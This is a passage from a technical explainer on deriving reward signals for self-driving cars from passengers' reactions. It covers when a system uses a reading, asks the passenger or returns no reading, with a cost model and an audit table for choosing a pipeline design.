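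Language models also have the advantage of context. Reactions to the coffee robot's errors came almost 19 seconds after the errors on average, so a decoder that receives two seconds of video often can't connect a reaction to its cause. A language model with a log of events at least has the information to do so.

A language model can also take on a new task with a new prompt, whereas the network that predicts brain responses to braking would need new recordings. The language model also leaves a record that a passenger or an investigator can read without special training, which matters if someone disputes what the car learned from their reactions.

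These advantages shrink as an audit collects ratings, because the same ratings can train a decoder. It is reasonable to start with the language model and have a decoder read the signal once the decoder does better on new people. The language model can still supply the context.

### When to ask the person

Some ambiguities remain however well a system reads the signal. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a robot that learns to carry a cup from human demonstrations. If the demonstrations pass a laptop at widely varying distances, the people may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The researchers model the probability of a demonstration $\tau$ as

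$$P(\tau)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ measures feature $i$, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product of $\beta_i$ and $\theta_i$ affects the demonstrations, so indifference and inattention produce the same data. A calm pulse is ambiguous in the same way, because the passenger may not mind sharp lane changes or may have been reading.

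Their robot names the feature it is uncertain about ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and requests new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, this raised the quality of the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Demonstrations without any explanation lowered it by 0.018, and demonstrations after watching the robot's own attempt lowered it by 0.016. The advantage was statistically clear but small. The robot named the right feature every time because the experimenters had chosen it, and a robot in ordinary use couldn't be sure of naming the right one.

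Questions have a cost too, especially for someone who is driving. Let $p$ be the probability that a reading is wrong, $W$ the cost of a wrong reward, $Q$ the cost of a question, $e$ the share of answers that are wrong, and $L$ the cost of losing the example. The expected costs are then

$$\text{use the reading: } pW,\qquad \text{ask: } Q+eW,\qquad \text{no reading: } L.$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that $W=10$, $Q=2$, $e=0.05$ and $L=3$:

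| Choice | If 10% of readings are wrong | If 38% of readings are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Use the reading | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Ask the person | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Return no reading | 3.0 | 3.0 |

In the worked audit, labels with a stated confidence of 90% were wrong 38% of the time. A developer who trusted that confidence would use such a reading and expect a cost of 1, but the true expected cost would be 3.8, which is higher than the cost of asking. In heavy traffic, a question might cost 4 instead of 2, which would raise the total cost of asking to 4.5 and make returning no reading the best choice.

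These figures treat each moment separately, so they understate the value of some questions. If a passenger explains that she smiles when she is nervous, her answer can also correct later readings of her smiles.

### When to return no reading

The translation layer should return "no reading" when the camera can no longer detect the face, when a jolt has corrupted the pulse signal, or when the cues conflict and asking a question would be too disruptive. Several models almost never chose the "ambiguous" option in the gesture tests, so it is safer for ordinary code to make this decision, using sensor quality and corrected probabilities.

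When a reading is missing, the program should leave that moment out of training rather than give it a reward of zero. If similar lane changes average −0.3, a zero is better than average, and training could make the manoeuvre more frequent.

Leaving moments out can also bias the reward. If hard braking often shakes the wristband loose, the missing moments will include many of those that passengers disliked most. Developers should count the missing readings for each manoeuvre and ask passengers more questions about the manoeuvres with the most gaps, after the ride if necessary.

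### Matching the design to the audit

Several rows of this table can apply to the same pipeline:

| Audit result | Most likely explanation | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| A decoder with the reaction and the scene does no better than one with the scene alone | The reaction carries little usable information, or the decoder is too weak | Try another decoder or sensor, and ask people in the meantime |
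| The decoder does well, but swapping reactions hardly changes the translated reward | The language model relies on the scene | Limit the language model to context and let the decoder handle the signal |
| The decoder does well, but readers can't recover the ratings from the text | The description loses the information | Use finer descriptors, keep probabilities, or bypass the text |
| Readers can recover the ratings from the text, but the reward doesn't match them | The conversion to a number fails | Use a concept list and fit its weights to the ratings |
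| The translated reward beats both the decoder and the context-only baseline, and gets worse when reactions are swapped | The language model adds something useful | Keep it, and continue to check samples of its explanations |
| Stated confidence is much higher than accuracy | The confidence scores are unreliable | Correct them, then ask or return no reading when the expected cost is lower |
| The pipeline works for familiar passengers but not for new ones | People express the same preference differently | Ask each new passenger a few questions early on |
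| Average accuracy is good, but some disliked behaviour earns a high reward | The examples include too few failures of that kind | Postpone training and collect ratings of those failures |
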